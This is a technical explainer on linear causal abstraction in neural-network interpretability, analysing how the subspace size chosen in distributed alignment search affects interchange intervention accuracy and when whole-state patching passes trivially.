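# Subspace size and spurious success in linear causal abstraction of neural networks

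## How a linear subspace is used to test what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. Researchers can read every weight in a network and every number it produces on the way to an answer, but millions of numbers are not an explanation a person can follow. One common approach is to guess a short algorithm that would solve the task, then test whether some part of the network behaves the way a step of that algorithm should. The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Causal Abstraction* as a common language for most of the field's methods.

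The tests act on a network's *hidden state*. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a vector, which is a list of numbers called activations. The hidden state, h, is the vector at one chosen place in the network, and the width, d, is its length. In the small networks most common in this literature, d is 16 or 32. In Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter language model studied in *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), d is 4,096. A language model produces one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so choosing a place means choosing both a layer and a token position.

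### From a guess to a test

A hypothesised algorithm is represented as a small causal graph, with arrows showing which variables feed into which. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z. In the graph of this algorithm, x and y have arrows into an intermediate variable that holds their sum, and that variable and z have arrows into the output. The network's correct totals don't distinguish this graph from one that adds y and z first, because both algorithms give the same totals.

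An intervention can separate the two. Suppose the *base*, the input being processed, is (1, 2, 3), and the *source*, a second input that supplies a replacement value, is (4, 5, 6). We run the algorithm on the base but set the intermediate sum to 9, its value for the source. The output is 9 + 3 = 12. This prediction is quite specific, because the inputs themselves add up to 6 and 15. To intervene on the network in the same way, we run it on the source and record the activations at the place that supposedly holds x + y. Then we run it on the base, replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

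This operation is an *interchange intervention*. Many papers call it activation patching, though some authors also use that term for other edits to activations. It applies to language models with little change. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has an example with base "17+25=" and source "30+47=", where the variable under test is the carried one. The base has a carry and the source has none, so an algorithm that adds the base numbers but uses the source's carry outputs 32 instead of 42. The test is whether the language model also outputs 32 after the swap.

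Causal abstraction in the strict sense requires agreement every time. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every input and every intervention, translating the network's resulting state into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as performing the translated intervention on the algorithm itself. Trained networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report a graded score, the *interchange intervention accuracy* or IIA. For a set D of base and source pairs,

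$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they differ. An IIA of 1 means that the network did what the algorithm predicts on every pair tested.

Training a small classifier, called a probe, to read x + y off the hidden state would be simpler than performing a swap, but a probe detects information whether or not the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe succeeds on activations that, by construction, have no causal effect on the output. A swap that changes the answer shows at least that the later layers respond to what was swapped in.

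### Two neurons and a conjunction

The early tests swapped whole neurons or groups of neurons, on the assumption that each variable has its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network small enough to check by hand to show how that assumption can mislead.

The task is logical conjunction: two inputs, each true or false, and the answer is True only if both are true. The hypothesised algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂". The network encodes true as 1 and false as 0 and has two hidden neurons:

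$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,\qquad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

The network outputs True when O is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. The first layer only rotates the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of x₁ and x₂.

Suppose V₁ lives in H₁ and V₂ in H₂. Take base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), and swap V₁. The algorithm now has V₁ true from the source and V₂ true from the base, so it outputs True. The network does not:

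| Hidden state | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base, with H₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base, with the rotated coordinate Y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

One failure is enough to refute exact abstraction under this alignment. The average score is less severe. There are sixteen ways to pair a base with a source, and for V₁ the pair above is the only one on which the network and the algorithm disagree, which makes the IIA 15/16, or about 94%. (A network that always answered False would score 75% on the same pairs, so even in this toy case a raw IIA means little until one knows its floor.)

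The last row of the table shows the fix, which is to rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees into new coordinates (Y₁, Y₂). Because the network's first layer was a 20-degree rotation, Y₁ equals the first input and Y₂ equals the second. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's Y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again turns this into (0.60, 1.28), for which the later layer outputs True.

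That pair is easy because base and source differ only in their first input, so the state after the swap is the same as the source's state. Base (0, 1) with source (1, 0) is harder. The network outputs False on both inputs, but the algorithm outputs True when V₁ is taken from the source. Swapping Y₁ again gives (1, 1) in the rotated coordinates, and the network again outputs True. Copying the source's whole state would have given False. Over all the pairs, the rotated alignment has an IIA of 100%.

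The network was the same in the failed test and the successful one. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the first, negative conclusion "spurious", because the network had the structure but the researcher had looked for it along the wrong axes. Y₁ is a direction that runs across both neurons, which makes it a one-dimensional linear subspace of a two-dimensional hidden state. In larger networks, subspaces can have more dimensions, and their directions may involve every neuron in the layer.

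### Distributed alignment search

The right angle can be read off the weights of the conjunction network, but it isn't known in advance for a trained network. With hundreds of dimensions, there are also too many rotations to try one by one. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method from the 2023 paper, instead learns the rotation by gradient descent.

The rotation is an example of what *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state so that chosen coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. It has to be invertible because the edited state must be converted back to the original coordinates before it returns to the network. DAS restricts the map to orthogonal matrices, which rotate (and possibly reflect) the hidden state without stretching it. The restriction matters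 because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map free to take any form can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task.

Before the search starts, the researcher picks the algorithm, the place in the network, and the number of coordinates k that will stand for the variable. The search then repeats these steps over many base and source pairs, starting from a random orthogonal matrix R:

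1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Rotate both, giving $Rh_b$ and $Rh_s$.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base by those of the rotated source. Leave the other d − k alone.
4. Rotate back with $R^{-1}$, put the result where the base's hidden state was, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's output with the output of the algorithm under the matching intervention, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

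Steps 2 to 4 amount to a single formula. Write $P_k$ for the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. An orthogonal matrix has its transpose as its inverse, so the new hidden state is

$$h' = h_b + R^{\top}P_kR\,(h_s - h_b)$$

The matrix $R^{\top}P_kR$ is the projection onto the chosen subspace. The intervention takes the difference between the two hidden states, keeps the part inside the subspace, and adds that part to the base. The result depends on the subspace but not on the choice of axes within it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic, therefore stores only k directions, as a matrix of d rows and k columns.

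Gradient descent cannot work with IIA, which only counts hits and misses, so in step 5 DAS minimises the cross-entropy instead, a standard measure of how little probability the network gives to the answer the algorithm predicts. The gradient passes through the network's later layers to reach R, but the weights in those layers stay fixed, and so does the algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a paper on diagnosing such analyses, also describes both models as fixed and only the alignment as learned.

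The researcher chooses k, the dimensionality of each subspace, and gradient descent then finds the best rotation R for that choice. Geiger and colleagues list k among the "discrete hyperparameters", and the loss contains no term that favours a small k. The standard method still "requires a manual search over the subspace dimensionality k" (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026), although Wu and colleagues had already built a variant that learns k along with the rotation.

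Sutter and colleagues call this quantity the intervention size, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses "subspace size". The 2025 paper also describes how to divide the dimensions when an algorithm has more than one variable. Each variable gets its own block of rotated coordinates, a further block belongs to no variable and always keeps the base's values, and the block sizes add up to d. With two variables of size k, a double swap replaces 2k dimensions at once, and the new values for each block can come from a different source.

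A high IIA is usually taken as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Wu and colleagues count an algorithm as a faithful interpretation of a network when the algorithm's causal mechanisms abstract the network's under a particular alignment, and they use IIA to measure how closely this holds. In the pronoun study, a high IIA "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". However, DAS picks the rotation that makes the network agree with the algorithm, and the researcher then cites that same agreement as evidence for the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues score the learned rotation on fresh pairs, which guards against a rotation that merely fits its training examples but doesn't show whether the network uses the subspace when nobody is intervening. A *spurious alignment* is a high IIA for a variable that the network does not compute or use in its normal operation.

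### The hierarchical equality task

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from one small task, which psychologists had long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four items, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is the truth value of

$$(w = x) = (y = z)$$

The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if exactly one pair matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. Geiger and colleagues used a random vector for each item and trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers, which learned the task perfectly, even on vectors that were not in its training data. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with items of 4 numbers each, for a total of 16 inputs, and hidden layers of width 16.

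Both papers compare three candidate algorithms:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | What remains for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | whether w = x, and whether y = z | compare the two truth values |
| Left equality only | whether w = x | work out whether y = z, then compare |
| Identity of the first item | w itself | all of the comparisons |

All three algorithms solve the task, so distinguishing them requires interventions. In one example, the base is (A, A, B, C), for which the correct answer is False, and the source is (D, D, E, F). If the algorithm stores the left equality, the swap replaces True with True and the answer stays False. If it stores the first item, the swap replaces A with D, which makes both pairs unequal and changes the answer to True. The first two algorithms give the same answer after any swap of the left equality. "Both equalities" is the stronger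 claim because it also requires a separate subspace for the right-hand pair, and both subspaces have to work when swapped together.

Researchers can check every intervention in a toy version of the task. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it computes both equalities, and they allow only three possible items. That gives 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. When the items are random vectors, researchers can't list every intervention, so they sample. The 2023 experiment used 640,000 examples to train each rotation. Sutter and colleagues used 1,280,000 and drew them so that each equality held half the time, since two random vectors would otherwise almost never match.

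DAS reached an IIA of 100% for both equalities on the trained network, and Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". They reported the best of three runs, scored on the training examples. The perfect score came from the first hidden layer of a network of width 16, with k set to 8 for each equality. The two blocks of 8 take up all 16 dimensions, so swapping both replaces the base's entire hidden state.

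A larger k replaces more of the base's hidden state and changes the set of subspaces the search can choose from. Either effect could raise the IIA even if the network doesn't compute the variable in question. When a paper offers a high IIA as evidence about a network, some of that IIA could therefore have come from k, although this doesn't make the paper's conclusion wrong.

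## What grows as the subspace gets larger

Writing P for $R^{\top}P_kR$, the orthogonal projection onto the k-dimensional subspace, shortens the formula for a DAS swap to

$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$$

If k = 0, P is the zero matrix and the base's hidden state stays as it was. If k = d, the subspace is the whole space, P is the identity matrix, and

$$h' = h_b + (h_s - h_b) = h_s$$

This is whole-state replacement. The rotation R has dropped out, so every rotation gives the same intervention at k = d and DAS has nothing left to learn. (Whether that intervention passes the test depends on the variable and on the inputs.)

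For sizes in between, P splits the difference between source and base into two perpendicular parts. The swap adds one part to the base and leaves the other out. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole difference, so the fraction

$$\frac{\lVert P(h_s-h_b)\rVert^2}{\lVert h_s-h_b\rVert^2}$$

is a natural measure of how much the swap replaces. It is 0 when the base is unchanged and 1 when the result is the source's hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare learned swaps with whole-state replacement, and they use a related fact: the new hidden state always lies on the sphere that has $h_b$ and $h_s$ at opposite ends of a diameter.

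For a single pair of inputs, k hardly matters. For each point on that sphere, there is a one-dimensional subspace that reaches it, and the line along the difference reaches $h_s$ itself. But DAS learns one subspace for the whole dataset, and a line that suits one pair usually doesn't suit another. Raising k changes what one subspace can do for all the pairs at once. It affects both how much the intervention replaces and how much freedom the search has, and these two effects need separate measures.

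### The share of the difference that the swap replaces

Suppose nobody trains the subspace, and P projects onto a k-dimensional subspace drawn uniformly at random. No direction is special, so the average of P over many draws must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. Every projection onto k dimensions has trace k (the sum of its diagonal entries), while cI has trace cd. So c = k/d, and for any fixed difference Δ = $h_s - h_b$,

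$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P\Delta\rVert^2 = \Delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[P]\,\Delta = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

BERT, the language model in the second experiment of Geiger and colleagues, has hidden states of width 768. A random line captures 0.13% of the squared difference on average, and a random subspace of 256 dimensions captures a third. The share captured also varies little between large random subspaces of the same size. For k = 256 the standard deviation is about 2.4 percentage points, so nearly every draw captures between 28% and 38%.

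The same average holds for the effect on the output, as long as the later layers respond roughly linearly to the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, under this approximation, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts of the hidden state add up to the effect of replacing all of it. The average effect of d perpendicular directions is therefore 1/d of the total, and a random k-dimensional subspace has k/d of it on average. IIA doesn't grow in proportion to k, because it only measures whether the output is the predicted answer. A swap with a third of the full effect might change hardly any answers, or most of them, depending on how close the network was to changing its answer.

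A learned subspace can capture a share far from this average. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them. Applied to the differences, it finds the k dimensions that capture the largest possible share over a whole dataset. If the differences vary mostly along a few directions, a small k can capture nearly everything.

A subspace can also have a large effect while holding only a small share of the squared difference. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional swaps at the last hidden state before the output, which they call the readout. In tasks with two possible answers, they measured the angle between the average change in the hidden state and the direction to which the output responds. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, so the output direction held only about 3% of the squared length of the average change. Swapping along that one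 direction still changed the log odds of the two answers by a median of 1.000 times as much as copying the whole hidden state. So k/d is the right expectation for a subspace chosen at random, but a poor guide to what a well-chosen subspace of the same size will do.

### How much freedom the search has

The useful count is how many independent numbers it takes to specify a k-dimensional subspace, since there are infinitely many such subspaces for every k between 0 and d. In the conjunction network, which has two hidden neurons, a one-dimensional subspace is a line through the origin, and a single angle specifies it. A plane through the origin in three dimensions takes two numbers, which specify the direction of the line perpendicular to it.

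The general count starts from a matrix with d rows and k columns, whose columns are unit vectors that span the subspace. It has dk entries. Requiring unit length and right angles between the columns removes k(k + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. What remains still overcounts, because, as *A Grassmann Manifold Handbook* (2020) notes, many different matrices describe the same subspace. Rotating the columns within the subspace changes the matrix but not the swap, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. The two corrections sum to k², and the number of free parameters is

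$$dk - k^2 = k(d-k)$$

Mathematicians call the collection of all k-dimensional subspaces the Grassmann manifold, and *Uncertainty quantification for complex systems with very high dimensional response* (2017) gives the same formula for its dimension. A subspace changes only when one of its k directions tilts towards one of the d − k directions outside it, and there are k(d − k) such tilts.

At width 768 the two quantities compare as follows:

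| Subspace size k | Average share replaced by a random subspace | Free parameters k(d − k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 767 |
| 64 | 8.3% | 45,056 |
| 256 | 33.3% | 131,072 |
| 384 | 50% | 147,456 |
| 512 | 66.7% | 131,072 |
| 767 | 99.87% | 767 |
| 768 | 100% | 0 |

As k grows, the share replaced rises steadily, while the freedom of the search rises until k = 384, half the width, and then falls to zero. A rise in IIA up to k = 384 could therefore come from either increase.

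The last column is symmetric because every subspace has a complement, made up of all the directions perpendicular to it, and choosing one determines the other. Copying the complement from the source into the base gives $h_b + (I-P)(h_s-h_b)$, which equals $h_s + P(h_b-h_s)$, the source's hidden state with the original subspace taken from the base. Searching at k = 767 therefore means looking for the one direction to leave unchanged, which involves exactly as many free parameters as looking for the one direction to replace at k = 1.

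Those 767 parameters can still matter when the swap replaces almost everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained swaps at the readout that copy everything except one learned direction (k = d − 1). With the usual cross-entropy loss, these swaps changed the log odds significantly more than whole-state replacement (k = d) in 1,129 of 1,149 combinations of model and task. The gain comes from leaving out a direction that would have moved the output back towards the base's answer.

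The number of entries in the matrix that DAS trains doesn't measure this freedom. A full 768 × 768 rotation has 294,528 degrees of freedom for any k. With one variable, most of them only rotate the axes within the subspace or within its complement, which doesn't change the swap.

The number of free parameters, k(d − k), also does not measure how many different effects a search can produce. Going from k = 1 to k = 64 at width 768 multiplies it by about 59. In the two-answer tasks, however, the effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz obtained with 64 dimensions was a median of 0.97 to 1.00 times the effect with one dimension, depending on the model. The output in those tasks responds almost entirely to one direction, so the extra dimensions did not increase the effect. In a task where the answer is one of twenty names, one dimension achieved a median of only 0.15 to 0.23 times the effect of replacing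 the whole state, while 16 dimensions achieved 1.13 to 1.60 times that effect. Extra free parameters raise the score when the later layers respond to many directions, and k(d − k) does not take the later layers into account.

### Replacing the whole state with a small subspace

Whole-state replacement doesn't have to wait for k = d. Suppose the subspace contains the difference $h_s - h_b$ for every pair in the dataset. A projection leaves any vector that already lies in its subspace unchanged, so for every pair

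$$h' = h_b + P(h_s-h_b) = h_b + (h_s-h_b) = h_s$$

On these data, the intervention is identical to copying the entire hidden state, even though k may be much smaller than d. Tanyel and Ayvaz state this result and add that it holds whatever objective the researcher used to find the subspace. Some subspace of size r, the number of dimensions that the differences span, is therefore enough to match a full copy, however wide the network is.

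This can happen because the activations themselves have few dimensions. In the simplest case, all the differences are multiples of one vector, and a single direction carries everything. A neuron that outputs zero on every input adds nothing to any difference, so a layer with many such neurons has an r well below its width. Or take the first layer of a network with 16 input numbers, before the layer applies its nonlinear function. Its activations depend linearly on the input, up to a constant, so their differences span at most 16 dimensions even if the layer has 4,096 neurons. (After the nonlinear function this limit no longer holds.)

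Real activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so r strictly equals d and the argument holds only approximately. Suppose 50 principal components account for 99% of the squared differences at width 768. Swapping those 50 dimensions leaves out 1% of the squared difference on average, which is about a tenth of the difference's length, whereas a random subspace of size 50 would leave out more than 93%. A researcher who reported "50 of 768 dimensions" would be describing a swap close to whole-state replacement. The swap might still behave differently from whole-state replacement, because the later layers could respond strongly to the missing 1%. This is a realistic worry, since 3% of the squared change was enough for the full effect in the readout measurements.

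The formula for the freedom of the search should use d rather than r, because a subspace can tilt out of the span of the differences. The swap then moves the hidden state in directions in which no change of input ever moves it. If the later layers respond to those directions, the extra tilts give the search more options.

A small dataset can produce the same effect without any structure in the activations. The differences from n pairs span at most n dimensions, so if n is at most k, some k-dimensional subspace contains all of them. If every base and source comes from a pool of m inputs, the differences span at most m − 1 dimensions, however many pairs the researcher forms. The toy version of the equality task with three possible items has 81 inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs, but in a network of width 768, an 80-dimensional subspace would contain every difference among them. Including each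 pair in both directions adds no independent differences, because swapping base and source only reverses the sign.

Testing on fresh pairs can detect only one of these causes. If the subspace contains the training differences only because there were few of them, a new pair's difference will generally lie partly outside it. If differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the span of n training differences is a random subspace and captures only n/d of a new difference on average. But if the activations have few dimensions to begin with, new differences lie in the same small subspace as the old ones, and the swap still replaces the whole state. A good score on fresh pairs therefore rules out an accident of sampling, but the swap may still be copying everything.

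In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, for example, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry digit in two versions of Olmo-3-7B, a language model of width 4,096, as they worked through additions. Dalton used the variant of DAS that learns k along with the rotation, which produced subspaces of 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions. A subspace of 2,137 dimensions has about 4.2 million free parameters, and the search had 1,024 training pairs. The 256 tuning pairs and 64 held-out pairs bring the total to only 1,344 differences, so some subspaces of this size contain every difference in the study.

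Despite the large subspace, these swaps produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out pairs for one version of the model and 12.5% for the other. The search may not have found a subspace that contains the differences, or copying the whole hidden state at that place may not have exchanged the carry either. The scores don't distinguish these explanations. They do show that containment needs to be checked even when k is large, since DAS moves towards whole-state replacement only if doing so lowers its loss.

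### Several variables in one hidden state

The formulas so far describe one variable with one subspace. When two variables have perpendicular subspaces of equal size within the d dimensions, each subspace can have at most d/2 dimensions, so an intervention on one variable replaces at most half the coordinates.

Sharing also changes the count of free parameters. Giguere, Garcia and Mahadevan (2017), in *A Manifold Approach to Learning Mutually Orthogonal Subspaces*, work out the geometry for any number of perpendicular blocks. Rotations within a block change nothing, and only tilts between two different blocks matter. The count is therefore a sum of products, with one product of sizes for each pair of blocks, including the block that belongs to no variable. For two variables of size k and an unused block of size d − 2k, this gives

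$$k^2 + 2k(d-2k) = 2kd - 3k^2$$

which peaks at a third of the width instead of half. With one variable the formula reduces to k(d − k), as it should.

Geiger and colleagues' second experiment happens to include this peak. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether one of the differing words entails the other. The largest setting gave each variable 256 of the 768 dimensions and left 256 unused. That allows 196,608 free parameters, the maximum for any division of 768 dimensions among two variables and an unused block. A double swap in this setting replaces 512 dimensions.

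The perfect score in the equality task, with two blocks of 8 at width 16, came from a setting with only 64 free parameters, fewer than the 85 for blocks of 5, 5 and 6. What stands out about it is the share replaced. If both variables take their values from the same source, the result is exactly that source's hidden state. If they take them from two different sources, the result is

$$h' = P_1h_{s_1} + P_2h_{s_2}$$

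where $P_1$ and $P_2$ project onto the two blocks. Nothing of the base remains, but the combined state is generally not a copy of either source's. The later layers still have to treat the two halves as the algorithm predicts, so this double swap is a harder test than copying one hidden state. Swapping a single variable is different again, since it keeps 8 dimensions of the base.

Having two variables also limits what containment can achieve. If the first variable's subspace contains every difference between the hidden states, the second variable's subspace is perpendicular to all of them. Swapping the second variable then changes nothing, which any test that swaps it separately should reveal. So at most one of the two variables can amount to whole-state replacement on its own.

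### Why a larger subspace can score lower

Increasing k doesn't guarantee that the best possible IIA will rise or even stay the same, because the subspaces of size k aren't among the candidates at size k + 1. At size k + 1, DAS must swap exactly k + 1 dimensions and can't switch off the extra one. In ordinary regression, a model with an extra predictor can always fit the training data at least as well, because it can give the new predictor a coefficient of zero.

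In the conjunction network, which has a two-dimensional hidden state, swapping the rotated coordinate Y₁ (k = 1) gave an IIA of 100% for the first variable. With k = 2, the swap copies the source's whole hidden state, so the second input also comes from the source, whereas the algorithm takes it from the base. The network's output then differs from the algorithm's on 4 of the 16 pairs, those in which the source's first input is true and the second inputs differ. The IIA therefore falls to 75% for every rotation.

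Adding a dimension to the subspace does no harm if the search can fill it with a spare direction, meaning one in which base and source never differ or one in which changes do not affect the later layers' output. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a version of this for outputs that respond to a single shared direction. The largest achievable effect is then roughly the same at every size below d, because the search can fill the rest of the subspace with spare directions. Wide networks probably have many of these, which would explain why published scores often rise with k, or level off, before any decline.

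The BERT experiment contains both patterns. At layer 9, the IIA for the two-variable algorithm rose from 0.96 to 0.99 and then 1.00 as k went from 64 to 128 and 256. At layer 11, it rose from 0.91 to 0.92 and then fell to 0.86. Each figure is the best of three runs scored on the training examples, so the drop doesn't show that the best available subspace got worse. The larger swap could have replaced something it should have left alone, or gradient descent could just have done worse on the larger problem.

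The best subspace at one size need not contain the best subspace at a smaller size. Szwagier and Pennec (2025), in *Nested subspace learning with flags*, call this the nestedness issue and demonstrate it on three standard machine learning problems, where the best line doesn't lie in the best plane. PCA, which maximises variance, is an exception because its best plane always contains the best line. DAS maximises agreement with an algorithm, and its solutions aren't guaranteed to be nested. A direction found at k = 1 may be missing from the subspace found at k = 2, so rising scores aren't evidence that the search keeps finding more of the same variable.

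Each size therefore needs its own search. Wu and colleagues point out that for a hidden state of width 1,024, one should in principle run DAS for every k from 1 to 1,024. A researcher who runs several sizes and keeps the highest score has in effect searched over all of them. Trying more sizes can't lower that highest score, even if the score drops at some of them.

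## When replacing the whole state passes the test

At k = d, every rotation copies the source's hidden state into the base. Suppose the later layers receive no other information about the base. The network then gives the same answer that it gives on the source. Write N(s) for that answer, and $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output on base b when its variable V takes the value it has on source s. A full copy passes the test on this pair exactly when

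$$N(s) = A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$$

If the network answers the source correctly, N(s) is the algorithm's ordinary output on the source, A(s), and the condition becomes $A(s) = A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$, which does not depend on the hidden state. Any network that solves the task will pass on a pair that meets this condition, whatever it computes internally, so the success is trivial. For an accurate network, the IIA of a full copy is the share of pairs that meet the condition. Researchers can calculate this share from the algorithm and the list of pairs before they run a search.

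### Two hypotheses and their scores

In the simplest case, V alone determines the output. The algorithm then always predicts A(s), and a full copy scores as high as the network's ordinary accuracy on the sources. The multiple-choice questions in *MIB* come close to this case. Each question asks for the colour of an object and offers four lettered options, and one variable is the letter of the right answer. The benchmark leaves out questions that the tested model gets wrong, so ordinary accuracy is 100%. For the letter variable, copying the whole vector scored 99% or 100% at the best layer of each of three language models, and DAS scored between 95% and 100%. The DAS scores can't show that the letter has a subspace of its own, because copying everything did at least as well.

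In the hierarchical equality task, let L be the truth value of the left equality, w = x, and R the truth value of the right equality, y = z. The correct answer is whether L = R. If the hypothesis is that the network stores only L, a swap takes L from the source and keeps R from the base. The algorithm therefore predicts the truth value of $L_s = R_b$, but a full copy gives the truth value of $L_s = R_s$. These agree exactly when $R_s = R_b$.

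For example, the base (A, A, B, C) has L true and R false. If the source is (D, D, E, F), the algorithm predicts False and a full copy also gives False. If the source is (D, D, E, E), the algorithm still predicts False, but a full copy gives True, so it fails.

For this hypothesis, a full copy scores at chance (50%) if the right equality holds half the time, independently in base and source. Leaving the base alone (k = 0) also scores 50%, because the base's own answer is right whenever $L_b = L_s$.

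Geiger and colleagues found an IIA of 90% for the left equality in the first hidden layer of the width-16 network with k = 8, and 99% at width 32 with k = 16. A full copy cannot explain these scores, so on most pairs the swap must have transferred the source's left equality without its right equality. In the third hidden layer, the IIA was 50% at every size they tried. We would expect this if the layer holds little besides the final answer, since a swap then gives either the base's answer or the source's, and each is right half the time.

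### What decides whether a full copy passes

The network and the task are the same in all of the following hypotheses:

| Taken from the source | Algorithm's prediction | A full copy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Left equality | $L_s = R_b$ | when $R_s = R_b$ |
| Both equalities, from one source | $L_s = R_s$ | always |
| Both equalities, from sources s and t | $L_s = R_t$ | when $R_s = R_t$, if the copy comes from s |
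| The final answer | $L_s = R_s$ | always |

With a single source, even "both equalities" would be trivial to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues avoided this by using two different sources whenever they swapped both variables.

The mix of pairs matters as much as the hypothesis. If the right equality holds with probability p, independently in base and source, a full copy passes for the left equality with probability

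$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A full copy scores 50% at p = 0.5, 82% at p = 0.9 and 98% at p = 0.01. Random vectors almost never match by chance, so with careless sampling it would score close to 100%. Geiger and colleagues balanced their datasets across the two labels. If the two equalities are independent and equally frequent, the labels balance only when p = 0.5, so a full copy would score 50%. If the left equality held half the time and the right equality held at some other rate p, the labels would still balance, so balancing them would not prevent a full copy from scoring high.

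Researchers can also choose pairs on which a full copy must fail. In the carry example from *MIB*, with base 17 + 25 and source 30 + 47, the algorithm predicts 32 but a full copy gives 77. In the benchmark's questions about cities, half the base prompts ask about the attribute under test, such as the continent, and the answer should change. The other half ask about a different attribute, and the answer should stay the same. Copying everything about the city should therefore get only the first half right. Averaged over layers, full copies scored between 45% and 53%. About 50% is thus the baseline for judging a subspace on this design, although *MIB* calls the full-copy result a complete failure.

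When the base and source inputs differ only in the variable under test, replacing the base's whole state with the source's always passes, because every other variable has the same value in both.

### One token position is only part of the state

In the cases so far, the later layers receive nothing from the base. In a feed-forward network, replacing one hidden layer is enough to ensure this. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, attention lets later layers combine information from several token positions. After a copy at one position, those layers can still use the base's other words.

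Tanyel and Ayvaz call a place a complete cut if everything the output takes from the input passes through it. All positions of one layer together form a complete cut when base and source have the same length and their positions line up. The readout, which is the last hidden state at the last position, is also a complete cut. A full copy at either place gives exactly the source's output, but a full copy at a single position in an earlier layer usually doesn't. In one of their examples, the base and source are film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the whole vector of either word at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

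A partial copy can also move the output further than replacing the entire input does. In another model, Pythia-410m, copying the states at both words in layers 14 and 15 moved it about 20% further. The later layers evidently responded more strongly to the mixture of base and source than to the source alone.

Geiger and colleagues' BERT experiment also replaced only part of a layer. They searched the vector of one special token, because BERT classifies from that token's vector in the last layer. At layer 9, where they found the perfect score, later layers could still get information about the base's words from other positions, so even at k = 768 the swap wouldn't have guaranteed the source's answer.

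For the same reason, a full copy at one token can pass without being trivial. *MIB* has a second variable for its multiple-choice questions, the position of the right answer in the list. If the source's answer is second, the algorithm predicts the second letter in the base's list. When the lists use different letters, copying the source's entire state would give the wrong letter. On the colour questions, full copies at one token scored 77% and 68% at the best layer of two models, but 99% in Qwen-2.5. Qwen's vector at some layer probably holds the answer's position but not yet its letter, which later layers look up in the base. If so, the success is evidence about what that place in the network holds, although it doesn't show which dimensions hold the answer's position.

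### Whole-state patching as a reference

Scoring a full copy is usually called whole-state patching. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes it as "a rather crude baseline" because one hidden state carries many variables at once. This is a fair objection to using it to locate a variable, but as a reference score it has an advantage over any learned subspace because it involves no training. It measures what the network itself passes on when the state at that place changes, and it needs only a few runs of the network per pair.

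If the algorithm's prediction for every pair is the source's own answer, a subspace that matches the full copy has not separated the variable from anything else. If the prediction often differs from the source's answer, a good subspace should beat the full copy, as one did for the left equality, though small subspaces can also do this spuriously. To know which case applies, the reader needs more than an IIA of 95%. The reader also needs the full copy's score and the share of pairs on which that copy passes by construction.

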